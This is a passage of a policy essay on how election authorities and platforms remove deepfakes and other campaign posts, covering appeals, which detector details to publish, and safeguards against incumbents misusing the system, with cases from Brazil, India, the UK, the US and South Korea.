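This procedure is practical only if there are few removals. If 200 authors appeal each day and each case takes 45 minutes, the tribunal needs 150 hours of work a day, or 25 people who each spend six hours on cases. With 2,000 appeals a day, it would need 250 people. Before setting its threshold for removal, an authority should therefore estimate how many appeals the tribunal can decide in a day.

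### Deceivers and delay

The main objection is that dishonest people will exploit these rights. Someone who has forged a minister's confession can demand reasons, request more time and keep the recording online until the polls close, even if the appeal eventually fails.

But an appeal does not have to suspend the removal. In Brazil, a single judge's order takes effect at once and is reviewed later. An authority with strong evidence can do the same, keeping the forged confession down while the forger appeals. An honest author whose post was wrongly removed would then lose about a day, which is serious but much less than the rest of the campaign. While the evidence is weak, the post should stay up, and the minister can publish a denial.

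Giving notice is also unlikely to help forgers much, because they can see that a post has disappeared and can upload it again with or without an explanation. The notice should still leave out details that would help someone evade the detector, such as the exact score that triggers a flag.

A group could also try to overwhelm the tribunal with thousands of baseless appeals. The tribunal could accept only one appeal per post and require its author to confirm their identity confidentially. The Digital Services Act similarly requires platforms to suspend the handling of complaints from people who frequently file clearly unfounded ones.

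A one-day appeal begun on the final day cannot finish before the polls close, so any wrongful removal that day would stand for the rest of the election. The authority should therefore remove only what it can check against its own records that day, such as a false polling date, and otherwise rely on warnings and denials. Some effective forgeries would then stay online during the most important hours of the campaign. A judge on duty overnight could reduce this problem by hearing both sides by phone, but would often have no better evidence about a supposedly leaked recording than the authority does.

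## What to publish, and how to check public trust afterwards

Voters who want to know whether the whole system was fair need records that only the authority or the platform holds, because an appeal can show only whether one removal was justified. McSherry (2026) notes in *Social Media When Elections Are Close* that Meta blamed mistakes both for suspending the No Kings account and for its treatment of the candidates in Brazil. Without published error rates, nobody outside the company can tell an isolated mistake from a pattern.

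Election authorities can also tell the public too little. According to Ball, Vijay Rangarajan of the UK's Electoral Commission said in October 2026 that the commission thought it had detected "algorithmic bias" on at least one social network. He described a network that changes its recommendations at election time to favour one political viewpoint, but he did not name it. He may have had good reasons, but without the name, voters cannot check the accusation and the company cannot answer it.

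### Five things to disclose

An authority could publish five kinds of information, which carry different risks:

| Information | Who needs it most | Harm that publishing it could do |
|---|---|---|
| The rule, including the signals that trigger a flag | Anyone who posts about the campaign | Deceivers can avoid a signal, for example by stripping out an AI tag |
| The threshold | Auditors and courts | A forger with the same detector can aim just below it |
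| Tested error rates | Voters, and legislators deciding whether to keep the system | Detailed figures on misses show forgers the weak spots |
| Each removal request or order, with reasons | The post's author, courts and researchers | It can repeat a lie or expose a private person |
| Totals by party and by result on appeal | Parties and journalists | Parties can quote raw counts misleadingly, and very small counts can identify people |

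Publishing the law is not enough if the software enforcing it responds to something other than what the law prohibits. Brazil's electoral court published its AI blackout seven months before the vote, but Meta did not explain which signals would lead to a removal. If an AI tag was one of them, a newspaper that knew this could have checked its graphics for the tag in advance.

An authority can publish the certainty it requires, such as a 90 per cent probability that a post breaks the rule, but withhold the corresponding detector score, which could help forgers. Voters can then see how cautious the authority is, and forgers learn almost nothing they can use.

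A public entry for each request or order could give the date, the official body, the rule, the reasons and the outcome. The post itself could go into an archive open only to researchers and courts, so that the authority does not spread a forged confession, for example, to a new audience. Requests need entries too, because a platform that grants one may record it only as a decision under its own rules.

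### Does a public threshold help deceivers?

Suppose a system scores a forged video confession at 0.97 and flags anything above 0.8. The forger can lower the score by compressing the video or adding noise, but each change makes the forgery less convincing. If he knows the threshold, he can stop at 0.79 and keep the picture as sharp as possible. Otherwise he has to guess how much quality to give up.

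Publishing a detector's threshold, such as 0.8, helps a forger only if he can score his own clip with the same detector. He may be able to, because some detectors are free to download or on sale. But a forger who has the detector can often find the threshold himself. He posts a harmless AI clip that scores 0.5, sees whether it disappears, and repeats the test with a clip that scores in the middle of the remaining range. Each test halves the range, so ten tests narrow it to about 0.001.

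A forger can easily test detection software by posting clips if the software removes posts automatically, but testing is much harder when people review the flags, because a clip may stay up for reasons unrelated to its score. In the UK pilot, analysts took no action on most flags, so a forger would have learned little from seeing which test clips stayed up.

There are three common proposals for avoiding the problem:

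- **Publish error rates instead of scores.** This works well for false positives. Knowing that a system wrongly flags one lawful post in 1,000 does not help anyone get a forgery past it. But a report that the system misses 60 per cent of cloned voices in Welsh tells a forger what to make. An authority could publish detailed false positive rates during the campaign, with one overall detection rate, and give the breakdown of misses later.
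- **Give auditors full access.** Auditors can check the scores and logs without showing them to forgers. The public then has to trust the auditors, which depends on who appoints them.
- **Release the threshold after the vote.** This protects the current campaign, but it may weaken the system in the next one. Brazil had only three weeks between rounds. Late release also does nothing for a candidate who needs the information before polling day.

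Publishing the threshold after the vote is more convincing if the authority can prove that it has not changed the number in the meantime. Before the campaign, it can combine the threshold with a long random number, compute a digital fingerprint of the two and publish only the fingerprint. After the vote it publishes both numbers, and anyone can check that they produce the same fingerprint. Alternatively, a court could hold the threshold in a sealed envelope. Neither method proves that the software used that threshold, so an auditor still has to compare it with the logs.

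Secrecy can also make a system less accurate. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme et al., 2021) uses a mathematical model to show that a secret classifier can make more mistakes than a public one when the people it judges try to guess its rules and adapt. Its main example is credit scoring. Honest campaign staff may similarly change harmless posts because they fear a filter they do not understand.

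The objection that publication helps forgers evade detection is therefore strongest against publishing exact scores during a campaign, if removal is automatic and forgers can obtain the detector. It is a poor reason to withhold the required level of certainty, the false positive rate, the totals or the grounds for an order. It is also a weak reason for secrecy about AI tags, because forgers already know they can strip metadata. That secrecy mainly hurts people who never thought of their posts as AI content.

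### The UK's register

The UK government has a register of public-sector algorithms, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS). The *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) requires central government bodies to publish a record for any tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public. This includes pilots and tools that only score or sort cases for a human. A deepfake detector that determines which posts an analyst sees seems to qualify.

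But the duty covers ministerial and non-ministerial departments, executive agencies and certain other public bodies attached to government. The Electoral Commission probably falls outside it because the commission answers to Parliament. The Home Office, whose innovation unit helped to deliver the commission's pilot, is covered, but only for tools it is using. According to Local Government Lawyer's *Electoral Commission launches pilot to detect deepfakes ahead of May elections*, the commission was responsible for the monitoring. Each body could therefore argue that the duty did not apply to it. Police forces, to which the commission can refer posts, are also exempt. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Response* to an information request listed only two police records.

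The policy partly allows for the evasion objection. A body may withhold details because of "a risk of gaming the tool", but it should normally publish a vaguer description instead of nothing. The policy also warns against using commercial secrecy too broadly. Enforcement is fairly weak. Under *Publish a record of algorithmic tools using the ATRS* (2025), a department that asks for funding without meeting the commitment has to explain why, but does not automatically lose the funding.

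An election body can publish such information anyway. The Australian Electoral Commission (2026), for example, publishes a statement on its use of AI and must update it at least once a year and whenever its approach changes substantially.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on "high-risk" systems, including some connected with elections. A commission's deepfake detector probably isn't one of them.

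The relevant entry covers AI intended to influence the outcome of an election or how people vote. The European Partnership for Democracy's *Intentionality Unlocked* (2026) explains that under the European Commission's draft guidelines, the system must be meant to influence voters and voters must be directly exposed to its output. A detector that sends scores to an analyst seems to meet neither condition. The Commission's examples of high-risk systems include political ad targeting and apps that recommend a party, but none of its election examples is a content classifier run by an election authority.

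Software that automatically hides posts is a harder case because it changes what voters see. EPD has asked the European Commission to clarify how the entry applies to moderation and recommendation systems tuned to suppress or amplify electoral content. The final guidelines were due by the end of 2026.

Two other entries could apply. One covers AI that helps a judge interpret facts or apply the law, which could include a detector that an electoral court uses to check whether a recording is fake. The other covers AI that helps the police evaluate the reliability of evidence. The European Commission's 2021 proposal had a separate entry for deepfake detection by law enforcement, but the final law left it out.

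If a commission's software fits a use on the high-risk list, adding a human reviewer would not take it off the list. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), classification depends on what a system is for, and the list of uses is exhaustive.

Even for systems on the list, the duties will not apply until 2 December 2027, because a July 2026 amendment postponed them, according to AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*. They would also do little for voters. The Act requires suppliers to state a system's accuracy in the instructions for its users, but it does not require an authority to publish how often the software was wrong in a campaign.

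### Platform reports and public archives

The EU's Digital Services Act requires more disclosure from platforms. According to *AI Act High-Risk Deadline*, the largest platforms had to publish their first standardised reports by the end of February 2026, covering July to December 2025, and include accuracy rates for automated moderation. Ireland held its presidential election during that period. The law requires these platforms to report accuracy for each language, which could expose a detector that fails in Irish, but it does not require separate figures for each party or for election posts.

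The EU also runs a public database of platforms' reasons for removing content. Platforms do not have to give these reasons when an official has ordered the removal under Article 9, so the database is less useful for studying state censorship than for studying companies' own decisions. The platforms' reports must still include the number of orders.

Lumen, an archive that began as a research project at American universities, collects removal requests that companies choose to share. It has exposed many abusive requests, but a company can stop contributing, as Twitter did in 2023. Brazil has a more dependable model for one kind of case. Since 2024, its campaign rules have provided for a public repository of electoral court decisions that remove false claims about the integrity of the election. Entries include the full text of the decision and a description of the post. This is possible partly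 because judges write reasons, whereas an official who ticks a box on a portal leaves much less to publish.

### Brazil's compliance plans

Brazil requires more disclosure about platforms' election software than most countries do. The Tribunal Superior Eleitoral's *Portaria TSE Nº 463* (2026), or Ordinance 463, required large platforms, generally those of companies with more than five million monthly users in Brazil, to give the court a compliance plan by 16 August, the day the official campaign began.

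Each plan has a public part and a restricted part. The public must be able to see that a measure exists, broadly how it works, which duty it serves and an overall figure for its results. A platform may restrict technical details such as classification criteria, test methods and detailed data. Only designated court staff and contractors can read these details, and the court runs any audit itself. A platform can refuse to give the court a trade secret, but the court's president decides whether the refusal is justified and publicly records any unjustified refusal.

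Critics feared the plans would reward companies for deleting too much. Lawyers told Rechmann and Ramalho (2026), in *Nova portaria do TSE incentiva remoção preventiva de conteúdos eleitorais*, that platforms might remove lawful posts as a precaution. One of them, Peterson Vivan, objected that a platform takes over a judge's role when it decides alone what is "notoriously untrue".

The ordinance provides some protection against this by ruling out fixed removal targets and requiring platforms to describe safeguards for lawful content. For false claims and certain paid posts, the plan must also refer to the false positive rate, although a platform can use a qualitative indicator if it cannot measure the rate exactly.

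The final reports, due by 19 December 2026, must state how many moderation measures platforms took on their own initiative. The list of required contents does not include the number of removals the platforms later reversed. A company that reports 50,000 removals may therefore look more diligent than one that reports 5,000, even if most of the extra removals were mistakes.

The part about the AI blackout is more one-sided. It calls for controls against "undue exceptions", meaning posts that escape the ban, and for a backup plan in case the automatic cut-off fails, but not for a false positive rate. Newspaper graphics removed by mistake, as Estadão says its posts were, might therefore appear in a final report only if Meta counts the removals as a technical failure.

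None of this proves that the ordinance caused October's removals, because platforms were already liable for leaving banned AI content up. But the critics are right about the incentive, and the court could correct much of the problem by requiring platforms to report reversals as well as removals.

The process was also slow. Platforms have at least ten working days to answer the court's questions about a plan. If the court had asked on the Monday after the first round about the blackout, the answer might not have arrived until about 20 October, two days before the second blackout.

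### A model disclosure

A useful report on a campaign could fit on one page. It would state the rule, the required certainty and the date of any change to the threshold, followed by a table like this one, which uses invented numbers:

| | Governing party | Main opposition |
|---|---|---|
| Posts scanned | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| Tested false positive rate | 0.10% | 0.11% |
| Posts flagged | 120 | 130 |
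| Posts removed | 40 | 60 |
| Appeals filed | 22 | 34 |
| Appeals decided before the vote | 20 | 20 |
| Removals reversed | 3 | 12 |
| Median time to a decision | 19 hours | 52 hours |

The table shows that the tribunal reversed 60 per cent of the opposition removals it considered and 15 per cent of the governing party's. With 20 cases on each side, a gap that large would arise by chance less than 1 time in 100. The authority could omit this problem and still truthfully announce that its software treats both sides alike and that the tribunal reversed only 15 of 100 removals.

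The software is probably not the main cause, since its tested error rates are almost equal. The difference appears after the software flags a post. Reviewers removed 46 per cent of flagged opposition posts and 33 per cent of the governing party's. The opposition also waited much longer for decisions, and 14 of its appeals were still undecided on polling day, compared with two from the governing party.

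The table does not prove bias. The opposition may have appealed only its best cases, or it may have broken the rule more often. If half of the governing party's 20 undecided or unappealed removals were also wrong, its total would be 13 mistakes in 40 removals, a higher rate than the opposition's 12 confirmed mistakes in 60. Someone has to examine the remaining removals to find out.

### Checking the system after the vote

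The politically mixed panel that tests the software for bias could do this after the vote. It should review all the removed posts, whether or not anyone appealed, along with the other flagged posts and a random sample of posts that the software passed.

Suppose the software scanned about a million posts and flagged 500, and the panel agrees with 400 of the flags. The panel also checks 4,000 randomly chosen unflagged posts and finds two that break the rule. Each sampled post represents about 250 unflagged posts, so the best estimate is 500 missed violations. The detection rate would be 400 out of 900, or 44 per cent.

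Two is too few for a precise estimate, however. The true number of missed violations could easily be from about 60 to 1,800, which would put the detection rate between about 18 and 87 per cent. The authority should publish this range, because 44 per cent on its own would look much more certain than it is. At two minutes a post, the work would take each panel member 150 hours, or about a month, which is reasonable for a national election.

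The authority has to start collecting posts for the evaluation before polling day. People delete posts and platforms remove them, so a sample collected in the month after the vote would miss some of the most important cases. Saving a small random sample every day would avoid this. The authority should delete the saved posts after the evaluation, because they could otherwise become a permanent file on what citizens said about politics.

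Outsiders can do part of this work without permission. O'Brien and Culloty's study of the Irish campaign is part of a series on elections in several EU countries, according to EDMO Ireland's *New report examines if tech companies acted* (2026). The study came out ten months after the vote. But outsiders cannot calculate an authority's false positive rate this way, because they do not have a record of what it flagged.

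Reversal rates are easier to collect, but readers can easily misinterpret them. A low rate may mean that most removals were right, that appeals were too slow to be worth the effort, or that people reviewed appeals against their own decisions. The panel's verdicts on unappealed removals would help distinguish these explanations.

### What the British polls measured

An authority also needs to know whether voters accept what it did. The British polls of 2026 are better evidence of fear of deepfakes than of trust in those who police them.

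Newswav's *UK faces 'democratic emergency' as 16 million see political deepfakes online* reports that the Demos poll on exposure to political deepfakes, which Opinium carried out between 30 April and 6 May, also found that 43 per cent were not confident they could recognise one. It cites a YouGov poll for Full Fact in March, in which 80 per cent were concerned about political misinformation and only 3 per cent found it very easy to tell whether an online video was real. People who doubt their own judgment may welcome official help, but they are also poorly placed to notice when officials make mistakes.

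How much people worry about manipulation depends partly on their politics. *Fake News, Real Concern* (Carman, 2026) reports on a Scottish survey from February 2026, in which about 735 people answered questions on threats such as deepfakes, AI-made fake news and foreign trolls. Labour voters were the most concerned and Reform UK voters the least. Carman suggests that people worry about manipulation when they think it hurts their own side. The year before, a misleadingly edited Reform advertisement had targeted Labour's Scottish leader.

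People who were more worried were also less satisfied with Scottish democracy, even after Carman allowed for age, party and views on independence. The survey cannot show whether the worry or the dissatisfaction came first. But if alarm about deepfakes reduces confidence in elections, a commission that announces every flag could damage the trust it wants to protect.

### Who people want to decide

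Experiments suggest that people care who moderates, but often care more about the decision itself. In *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*, Pan and colleagues (2022) showed American Facebook users a series of moderation decisions, each randomly attributed to paid contractors, an algorithm, an expert panel or a jury of users. Participants considered expert panels more legitimate than algorithms or juries, but whether they agreed with the decision mattered more than who had made it.

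The same seems true of government decisions in general. *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance* (Esaiasson et al., 2019) reports a large set of experiments in which people's willingness to accept a decision depended far more on whether they liked the outcome than on how officials had reached it. A fair procedure alone is therefore unlikely to satisfy the losing side. But the procedure still had some effect, and an authority can improve it for everyone, which it can't do with the outcome.

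*Common Sense or Censorship* (Gonçalves et al., 2023) tested 2,870 people in the United States, the Netherlands and Portugal. Participants rated moderation by an algorithm as more transparent than moderation by a person, especially when nobody explained the removal. Sending them to a platform's general guidelines made them trust the decision less. A notice that only cites "electoral rules", like the one Marcelo Moutinho received in Brazil, may therefore reduce trust.

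The evidence is mixed on whether people's views about removing posts depend on which party the removal hurts. In *Resolving Content Moderation Dilemmas Between Free Speech and Harmful Misinformation*, Kozyreva and colleagues (2023) asked 2,564 Americans what to do about hypothetical false posts, including election denial. The party of the person who posted had little effect on their answers. Republicans were less willing than Democrats to remove posts in every scenario, which suggests that the parties disagree about moderation itself. But in the experiment by Appel, Pan and Roberts, Democrats showed some tendency to leave up false headlines that helped their own party.

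None of these four moderation experiments attributed a removal to a court, an election commission or a government. An authority could easily fill this gap with a survey that describes the same removal to everyone but randomly varies which party lost the post and whether a judge, an official, a platform or software made the decision. If opposition voters accept a judge's removal of their party's post more readily than an official's, the authority would have evidence for giving the decision to judges.

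The survey should also ask the same people, before and after the vote, how much they trust the removal system and the vote count, because supporters of a losing party often lose trust in elections generally. If their trust in the removal system falls by 20 points and their trust in the count falls by 18, most of the drop in trust in the removal system probably comes from losing. If trust in the count falls by only three points, the removals deserve a closer look.

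High trust would not show that the system was fair, because voters cannot object to wrongful removals they never hear about. If a survey finds that 80 per cent of people trust the system but the panel finds that half of its removals were wrong, the authority should publish both figures and expect trust to fall.

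## Keeping incumbents from controlling the system

Incumbents can steer the policing of campaign speech without changing the software. They can choose the commissioners, write the rules, pick the supplier and decide which accounts to watch. They can also have some complaints handled before others, or use the collected posts for a different purpose.

### Appointing India's commissioners

For most of India's history, the government of the day alone chose the members of the Election Commission. In March 2023, the Supreme Court set up a temporary selection panel of the prime minister, the leader of the opposition and the Chief Justice, until Parliament passed a law on appointments. Parliament passed one that December, which replaced the Chief Justice on the panel with a cabinet minister.

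In *Dr. Jaya Thakur vs Union Of India*, the Supreme Court judge Dipankar Datta (2026) explains that the prime minister nominates that minister. The government side therefore has two of the three votes. A search committee headed by the law minister proposes five candidates, but the panel may consider others. In February 2025, the panel made Gyanesh Kumar Chief Election Commissioner over the written dissent of the opposition leader, Rahul Gandhi.

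Several people and civil society groups have challenged the law in the Supreme Court. The New Indian Express's *PM-picked minister can't defy him* (2026) reports that Datta, giving a preliminary opinion, thought the law might survive a direct attack on the Chief Justice's exclusion but also had to pass a "perception test". He did not think anyone could expect a minister to oppose the prime minister who had picked them. The second judge, Satish Chandra Sharma, wanted a larger bench to hear the case, as the government had asked. According to Choudhury's *Supreme Court constitutes 5-judge Constitution Bench*, five judges are due to start hearing it on 8 December 2026.

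India's government told the Supreme Court in 2024 that the Election Commission's independence does not come from having a judge on the selection panel. The argument has some merit, since T. N. Seshan, whom a government appointed in 1990 without any panel, became famous for enforcing campaign rules against powerful politicians. A Chief Election Commissioner is also as hard to remove as a Supreme Court judge. But Seshan's independence was partly luck. The commission also now expects platforms to act on its notices about AI content within three hours, which leaves little time to correct a partisan decision.

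Evidence that the commission enforces its AI rules unequally is thinner than the general allegations against it, but one case suggests it might. On the eve of voting in the state of Maharashtra in November 2024, the official account of the governing Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) posted what it called leaked audio implicating a member of a rival party and others in a scam. Fact-checkers concluded that at least three of the clips appeared to be AI-generated. Waghre found no public evidence that the commission had acted, and the posts were still up in January 2026.

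The commission had already shown it could act when it directed X to take down posts that April. It had also written to the presidents of both the BJP and the opposition Congress party about breaches of its campaign code. One case can't establish a pattern, and the commission may have doubted that the audio was fake. Kumar told reporters in August 2025 that the commission treats governing and opposition parties alike. The commission could support this claim by publishing every complaint about AI content, with the party concerned and the time taken to decide.

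### The fact-check unit

A government can also write rules that let it judge posts about itself. In April 2023, India's IT ministry amended the rules for platforms to cover posts about "any business of the Central Government" that a government fact-check unit identified as fake, false or misleading. A platform that left such a post up risked losing its protection from liability. Platforms would have removed the posts the unit identified, using whatever software they chose.

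The comedian Kunal Kamra and news organisations challenged the amendment in the Bombay High Court. Kamra argued that satirists could not work if the target of a joke decided whether it was misleading. The government replied that the unit would deal only with facts, not opinion or satire, and that a platform could leave a post up with a disclaimer.

Two judges split on the case in January 2024. Justice Neela Gokhale accepted the government's assurances. She thought officials were well placed to know the facts of government business, and that nobody should presume a unit biased just because the government appointed it. Justice Gautam Patel found that the amendment made the government the judge of its own cause. A third judge, A. S. Chandurkar, agreed with Patel that September, and the court struck the amendment down. Chandurkar found the words "fake or false or misleading" too vague, and rejected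 the idea that the state must ensure citizens receive only information it considers true.

Gokhale's argument is strongest for simple facts. If a post gives the wrong deadline for a benefit claim, the ministry knows best. But the ministry can publish the correct deadline without any power over the post. That power is most useful to the ministry when the facts are in dispute, as with hospital waiting lists, which is also when its verdict is least reliable.

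The government formally designated the unit on 20 March 2024, four days after the commission announced the dates of the general election. The Supreme Court suspended the designation the next day. Without that order, the unit would have had this power throughout a campaign in which the government's record was the main issue.

### Police and their critics in Delhi

In October 2026, protesters gathered in Delhi to demand Kumar's resignation. Opposition parties and the Cockroach Janta Party, a pressure group, had called the protest, according to *Silencing Digital Dissent* (2026) by the Indian digital rights group SFLC.in. They accused the commission of election irregularities and of illegally removing 130 million people from the electoral rolls. The police detained thousands of people. SFLC.in also tracked restrictions on the accounts of people who posted about the protests.

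The Delhi Police, who answer to the national home ministry, were monitoring social media themselves. On 12 October, police sources said platforms had taken down around 300 posts that allegedly spread rumours or were meant to cause unrest (Waje, 2026, *Delhi Police gets 300 social media posts taken down*). Two days later, *Delhi Police takes down 500 protest-related social media posts* (Hindustan Times, 2026) put the number at 500. The police said several of the posts came from accounts abroad, including in Pakistan.

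The operation was already under way by July, when SFLC.in (2026) objected to a police team that scanned platforms for "objectionable" content and sent removal notices. It is unclear whether the team used a classifier, which keywords it searched for, or how many of the 500 posts were lawful. The police have not published a list.

One case from the same week shows how hard it is for a force to police criticism of itself. Officers arrested a 24-year-old man for allegedly using AI to make a video of a policeman sexually harassing a woman journalist at a protest. Women journalists had also accused officers of sexual harassment, and the police said they were investigating those complaints separately. The video may well be fake, and if so it harms both an innocent officer and the women with genuine complaints. But the same force was investigating its own officers and deciding which posts about them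 were false.

The police acted against people on both sides. By 18 October, they had identified more than 37 accounts for allegedly misleading posts about the protests, including 17 with supposed links to right-wing groups. They had also arrested five people over attacks on protesters, according to The New Indian Express' *Delhi Police register 10 FIRs, arrest five over alleged assaults* (2026). This weakens the claim that the police were simply working for the government, but the evidence is incomplete because it is not known how the 500 removals were divided between the two sides.

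A dispute two weeks later concerned people who track such removals. York's *When the Watchdogs Are Silenced* (2026) reports that on 3 November, X told SFLC.in about police requests covering 42 web addresses. The targets included SFLC.in itself, the Internet Freedom Foundation and an account that compiles blocking orders. The grounds included alleged defamation of the Rashtriya Swayamsevak Sangh (RSS), a Hindu nationalist organisation closely tied to the BJP. The foundation said it would go to court if the police did not withdraw the notices, according to Newslaundry's *Delhi Police seeks to silence digital rights groups IFF, SFLC on X* (2026).

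The notices may not be genuine, although York, of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, treats them as such. *Takedown requests on X against Indian accounts that document online censorship* (2026) explains that the emails came from a server registered to the Delhi Police, but messages to the two police addresses in the notices bounced. Neither the police nor the government had confirmed the notices by 8 November. SFLC.in then tested X's form for law enforcement requests by using an invented email address to report one of its own posts. X logged the request and added a verification step later the same day.

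If the notices were real, police tried to silence groups that monitor police removals. If they were forged, someone outside the government impersonated the police, and a three-hour deadline would have given the platform little time to detect the forgery. In both cases, a public register of genuine notices would have helped.

Removals in India have also become far too numerous to check by hand. *Blocked, never told why*, by Surya and Usmani, reports that Meta restricted 5.44 million items there in the first half of 2026, up from 28,000 in the same period of 2025. Meta ran the software, and automatic removal of copies could explain part of the rise, but the total does not show how much.

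The government says that most removals over the past two years targeted financial fraud, child sexual abuse material and offences against women and children. SFLC.in's analysis of removals after a protest by young people in May 2026 found that most of the removed content was political. Both could be right, because SFLC.in looked at a smaller, more political set of posts. Surya and Usmani asked for information about notices sent through the government's Sahyog portal and received no answer. Only one of the Delhi police stations they contacted replied.

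Opposition politicians can use these powers too. In May 2024, police in Kolkata threatened people who had shared a synthetic video of Mamata Banerjee dancing. She was then chief minister of West Bengal and one of Prime Minister Narendra Modi's main opponents. Modi called a similar video of himself a "delight", as Waghre recounts, although he had earlier warned about deepfakes after seeing a video of himself that he believed was fake.

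### The British unit that recorded criticism

Britain's Counter Disinformation Unit began work in 2019 in the culture department. It looked for false information around elections, and from 2020 it concentrated on the pandemic. It could refer posts to platforms but could not order their removal.

In 2023, the privacy group Big Brother Watch published documents that it and others had obtained through freedom of information and personal data requests. The documents showed that the unit and related government teams had recorded lawful criticism of pandemic policy. Their files mentioned journalists, academics and David Davis, a Conservative MP who had questioned the modelling behind death forecasts. Davis belonged to the governing party, so comparing error rates between parties would have missed the problem.

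The government replied that the unit tracked themes rather than individuals, did not refer posts by MPs or journalists to platforms, and had not referred anyone named in the reports. The documents are therefore evidence of monitoring but not of censorship. Even so, a scientist who learns that a ministry has kept a record of her criticism may be more cautious next time, especially if she depends on public grants.

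Logically, a private company with government contracts worth more than £1 million, did some of the monitoring, using AI to search for posts. It is unclear which keywords or scores led its software to a particular post, or how many of the posts it collected were false. The government renamed the unit the National Security Online Information Team in 2023 but did not close it.

A company that supplies detection tools can decide what counts as a suspicious narrative, and if it hopes for another government contract, it has little reason to report that ministers are the source of one. No government is known to have chosen a supplier to help its own side. An election commission may also depend on the government for its tools, as the UK's did when the Home Office's innovation unit helped run its pilot. A minister could end such an arrangement just before an election, though the arrangement is not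 evidence that the government interfered in the pilot.

### From monitoring to deportation

In March 2025, the news site Axios reported that the US State Department planned to use AI to review the social media accounts of tens of thousands of foreign students and cancel the visas of those who appeared to support Hamas or other groups it classed as terrorist. It is unclear which software the department used, what threshold it set, or how often the software confused criticism of Israel with support for Hamas. A false positive here is much worse than one in a social media platform's moderation, because a student could lose her home and her degree.

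Two academic associations sued, and at a trial in July 2025 an immigration official testified that analysts had worked through a list of more than 5,000 names, most of them from Canary Mission, an anonymous website that profiles people it accuses of hating Israel or Jews. A private group with a strong political position had in effect written much of the government's watch list, and even a perfectly accurate classifier would not have corrected for its influence over who was on it.

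On 30 September 2025, Judge William Young ruled that senior officials had violated the First Amendment by targeting noncitizens for deportation over pro-Palestinian speech, in order to frighten others into silence. The government had denied that any such policy existed, and officials had argued that a visa is a privilege. Young held that noncitizens lawfully in the country have the same freedom of speech as citizens. In a separate case in May 2025, another federal judge ordered the release of Rümeysa Öztürk, a doctoral student whom agents had detained for six weeks after she co-wrote an opinion article in a student newspaper.

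Both rulings concerned what officials did with the results of using AI to read students' posts, and left open whether the government may use AI to read them at all. An election commission that collects millions of political posts should take such uses seriously, because its archive would be just as useful to an immigration office or a tax inspector. A student without citizenship may also say less about an election if she thinks either office could get the commission's files.

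### Independent bodies under suspicion

South Korea's National Election Commission is now under criminal investigation, although its appointment rules seem to protect it well from capture. The president appoints three of its nine members, the National Assembly chooses three and the Chief Justice nominates three, so no branch of government has a majority.

Yoon (2026) reports in *Data manipulation found at 30 election commissions* that investigators found 30 local commissions had entered false turnout figures during the 3 June 2026 elections. Staff had apparently entered hourly counts by mistake and then altered the overall tallies to match. A special counsel, an independent prosecutor for a single inquiry, searched the national commission's headquarters.

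The Korea Times' *1 election official arrested in alleged vote count manipulation case* (2026) reports that the final turnout figures were correct. On 24 November, a court approved the arrest of one regional official accused of hiding and forging a vote count sheet, but refused to detain seven others. The accusations are unproven, and the court's refusals count in the officials' favour. The motive for the turnout entries seems to have been hiding clerical errors rather than helping a party.

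There is no known link between the false entries and the commission's requests to delete deepfakes. But the same organisation keeps the records of both, and an official who will alter a turnout log to avoid embarrassment might also alter a deletion log. The commission also has an obvious conflict of interest over posts about the June count. In the days after the vote, it could easily have classed a partly true claim of false turnout figures as a baseless rumour. It is unclear whether it asked platforms to remove any such posts.

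The OECD's *AI Deepfake Videos Used for Election Misinformation* summarises a second South Korean case, in which a candidate's team in the race for governor of South Gyeongsang province allegedly made and spread deepfake videos to discredit an opponent. Police suspect that public officials took part, and investigators searched the incumbent governor's office. If the allegations are true, weak enforcement would have helped the incumbent, so abolishing the system would not be neutral.

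In Brazil, critics look at who appointed the judges. TSE (2026) lists Nunes Marques as president of the electoral court and André Mendonça as vice-president. Jair Bolsonaro, whose son Flávio was a candidate in the October 2026 presidential election, had appointed both to the Supreme Court. Dias Toffoli, who also sits on the electoral court, told a seminar in July that Brazilian judges can remove fraudulent content without waiting for a complaint.

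Both sides have criticized the court. In *Dois pesos e uma Meta*, Görgen, Santarém and colleagues (2026) contrasted how quickly the court acted against a pro-Lula channel with how slowly Meta corrected its AI tool. In 2022, when Alexandre de Moraes led the court, Jair Bolsonaro's supporters accused it of censoring the right. Moraes and his colleagues answered that they were defending the election from lies about the voting system.

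In 2026, Brazil's electoral court ruled for Lula's campaign against Meta and ordered the removal of posts from both campaigns. These rulings do not fit a simple story of loyalty to Bolsonaro. Brazil's system also makes it harder for presidents to benefit from their appointments, because Supreme Court justices serve until 75 and take turns leading the electoral court. A president who appoints a justice cannot know which election that justice will oversee.

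### Nine safeguards and their costs

No single measure closes all six routes. The table pairs each common proposal with the route it closes best.

| Safeguard | What it prevents | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-party appointment | One side choosing all the commissioners | Seats may stay empty while the parties argue |
| Judicial authorisation | Officials ordering removals alone | Hours of delay, and more judges |
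| Recusal when the authority is criticised | An authority suppressing complaints about itself | A second body has to be ready |
| Agreement between rival parties before removal | One-sided removals | Deadlock |
| Tamper-evident logs | Officials rewriting the record | Cheap, but no protection against false entries |
| Outside audit | Biased watch lists, queues and suppliers | Auditors see sensitive data |
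| Rules frozen before the campaign | A new rule aimed at a rival | Faults stay until after the vote |
| Expiry dates | Temporary powers becoming permanent | Renewal can become a routine vote |
| Ban on reusing data | Monitoring that becomes a file on critics | Police may lose evidence of crimes |

Judicial authorisation works as a check only if someone other than the judge requests the removal. An official who must persuade a judge has to identify the post and the rule it allegedly breaks, and the judge can refuse. A judge who finds a post, orders its removal and later hears the appeal provides no such check. Platforms also need to be able to verify that a judge approved the request. SFLC.in argues that Indian police need a magistrate's order before they can act on criminal defamation, but the court-order fields in the November notices were blank. Platforms could reject any notice that lacks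 a case number they can look up.

If a post accuses the electoral commission of losing ballots, another body should decide whether the post is false. But the commission should not have to recuse itself whenever a post insults it. Almost everyone criticises the commission during a close election, and a forger could delay action on a fake polling notice by several hours by adding "the commission is corrupt". The commission should recuse itself only when the decision depends on its own conduct. It could then still act on a wrong polling date, while an allegation of false turnout figures should go to a court.

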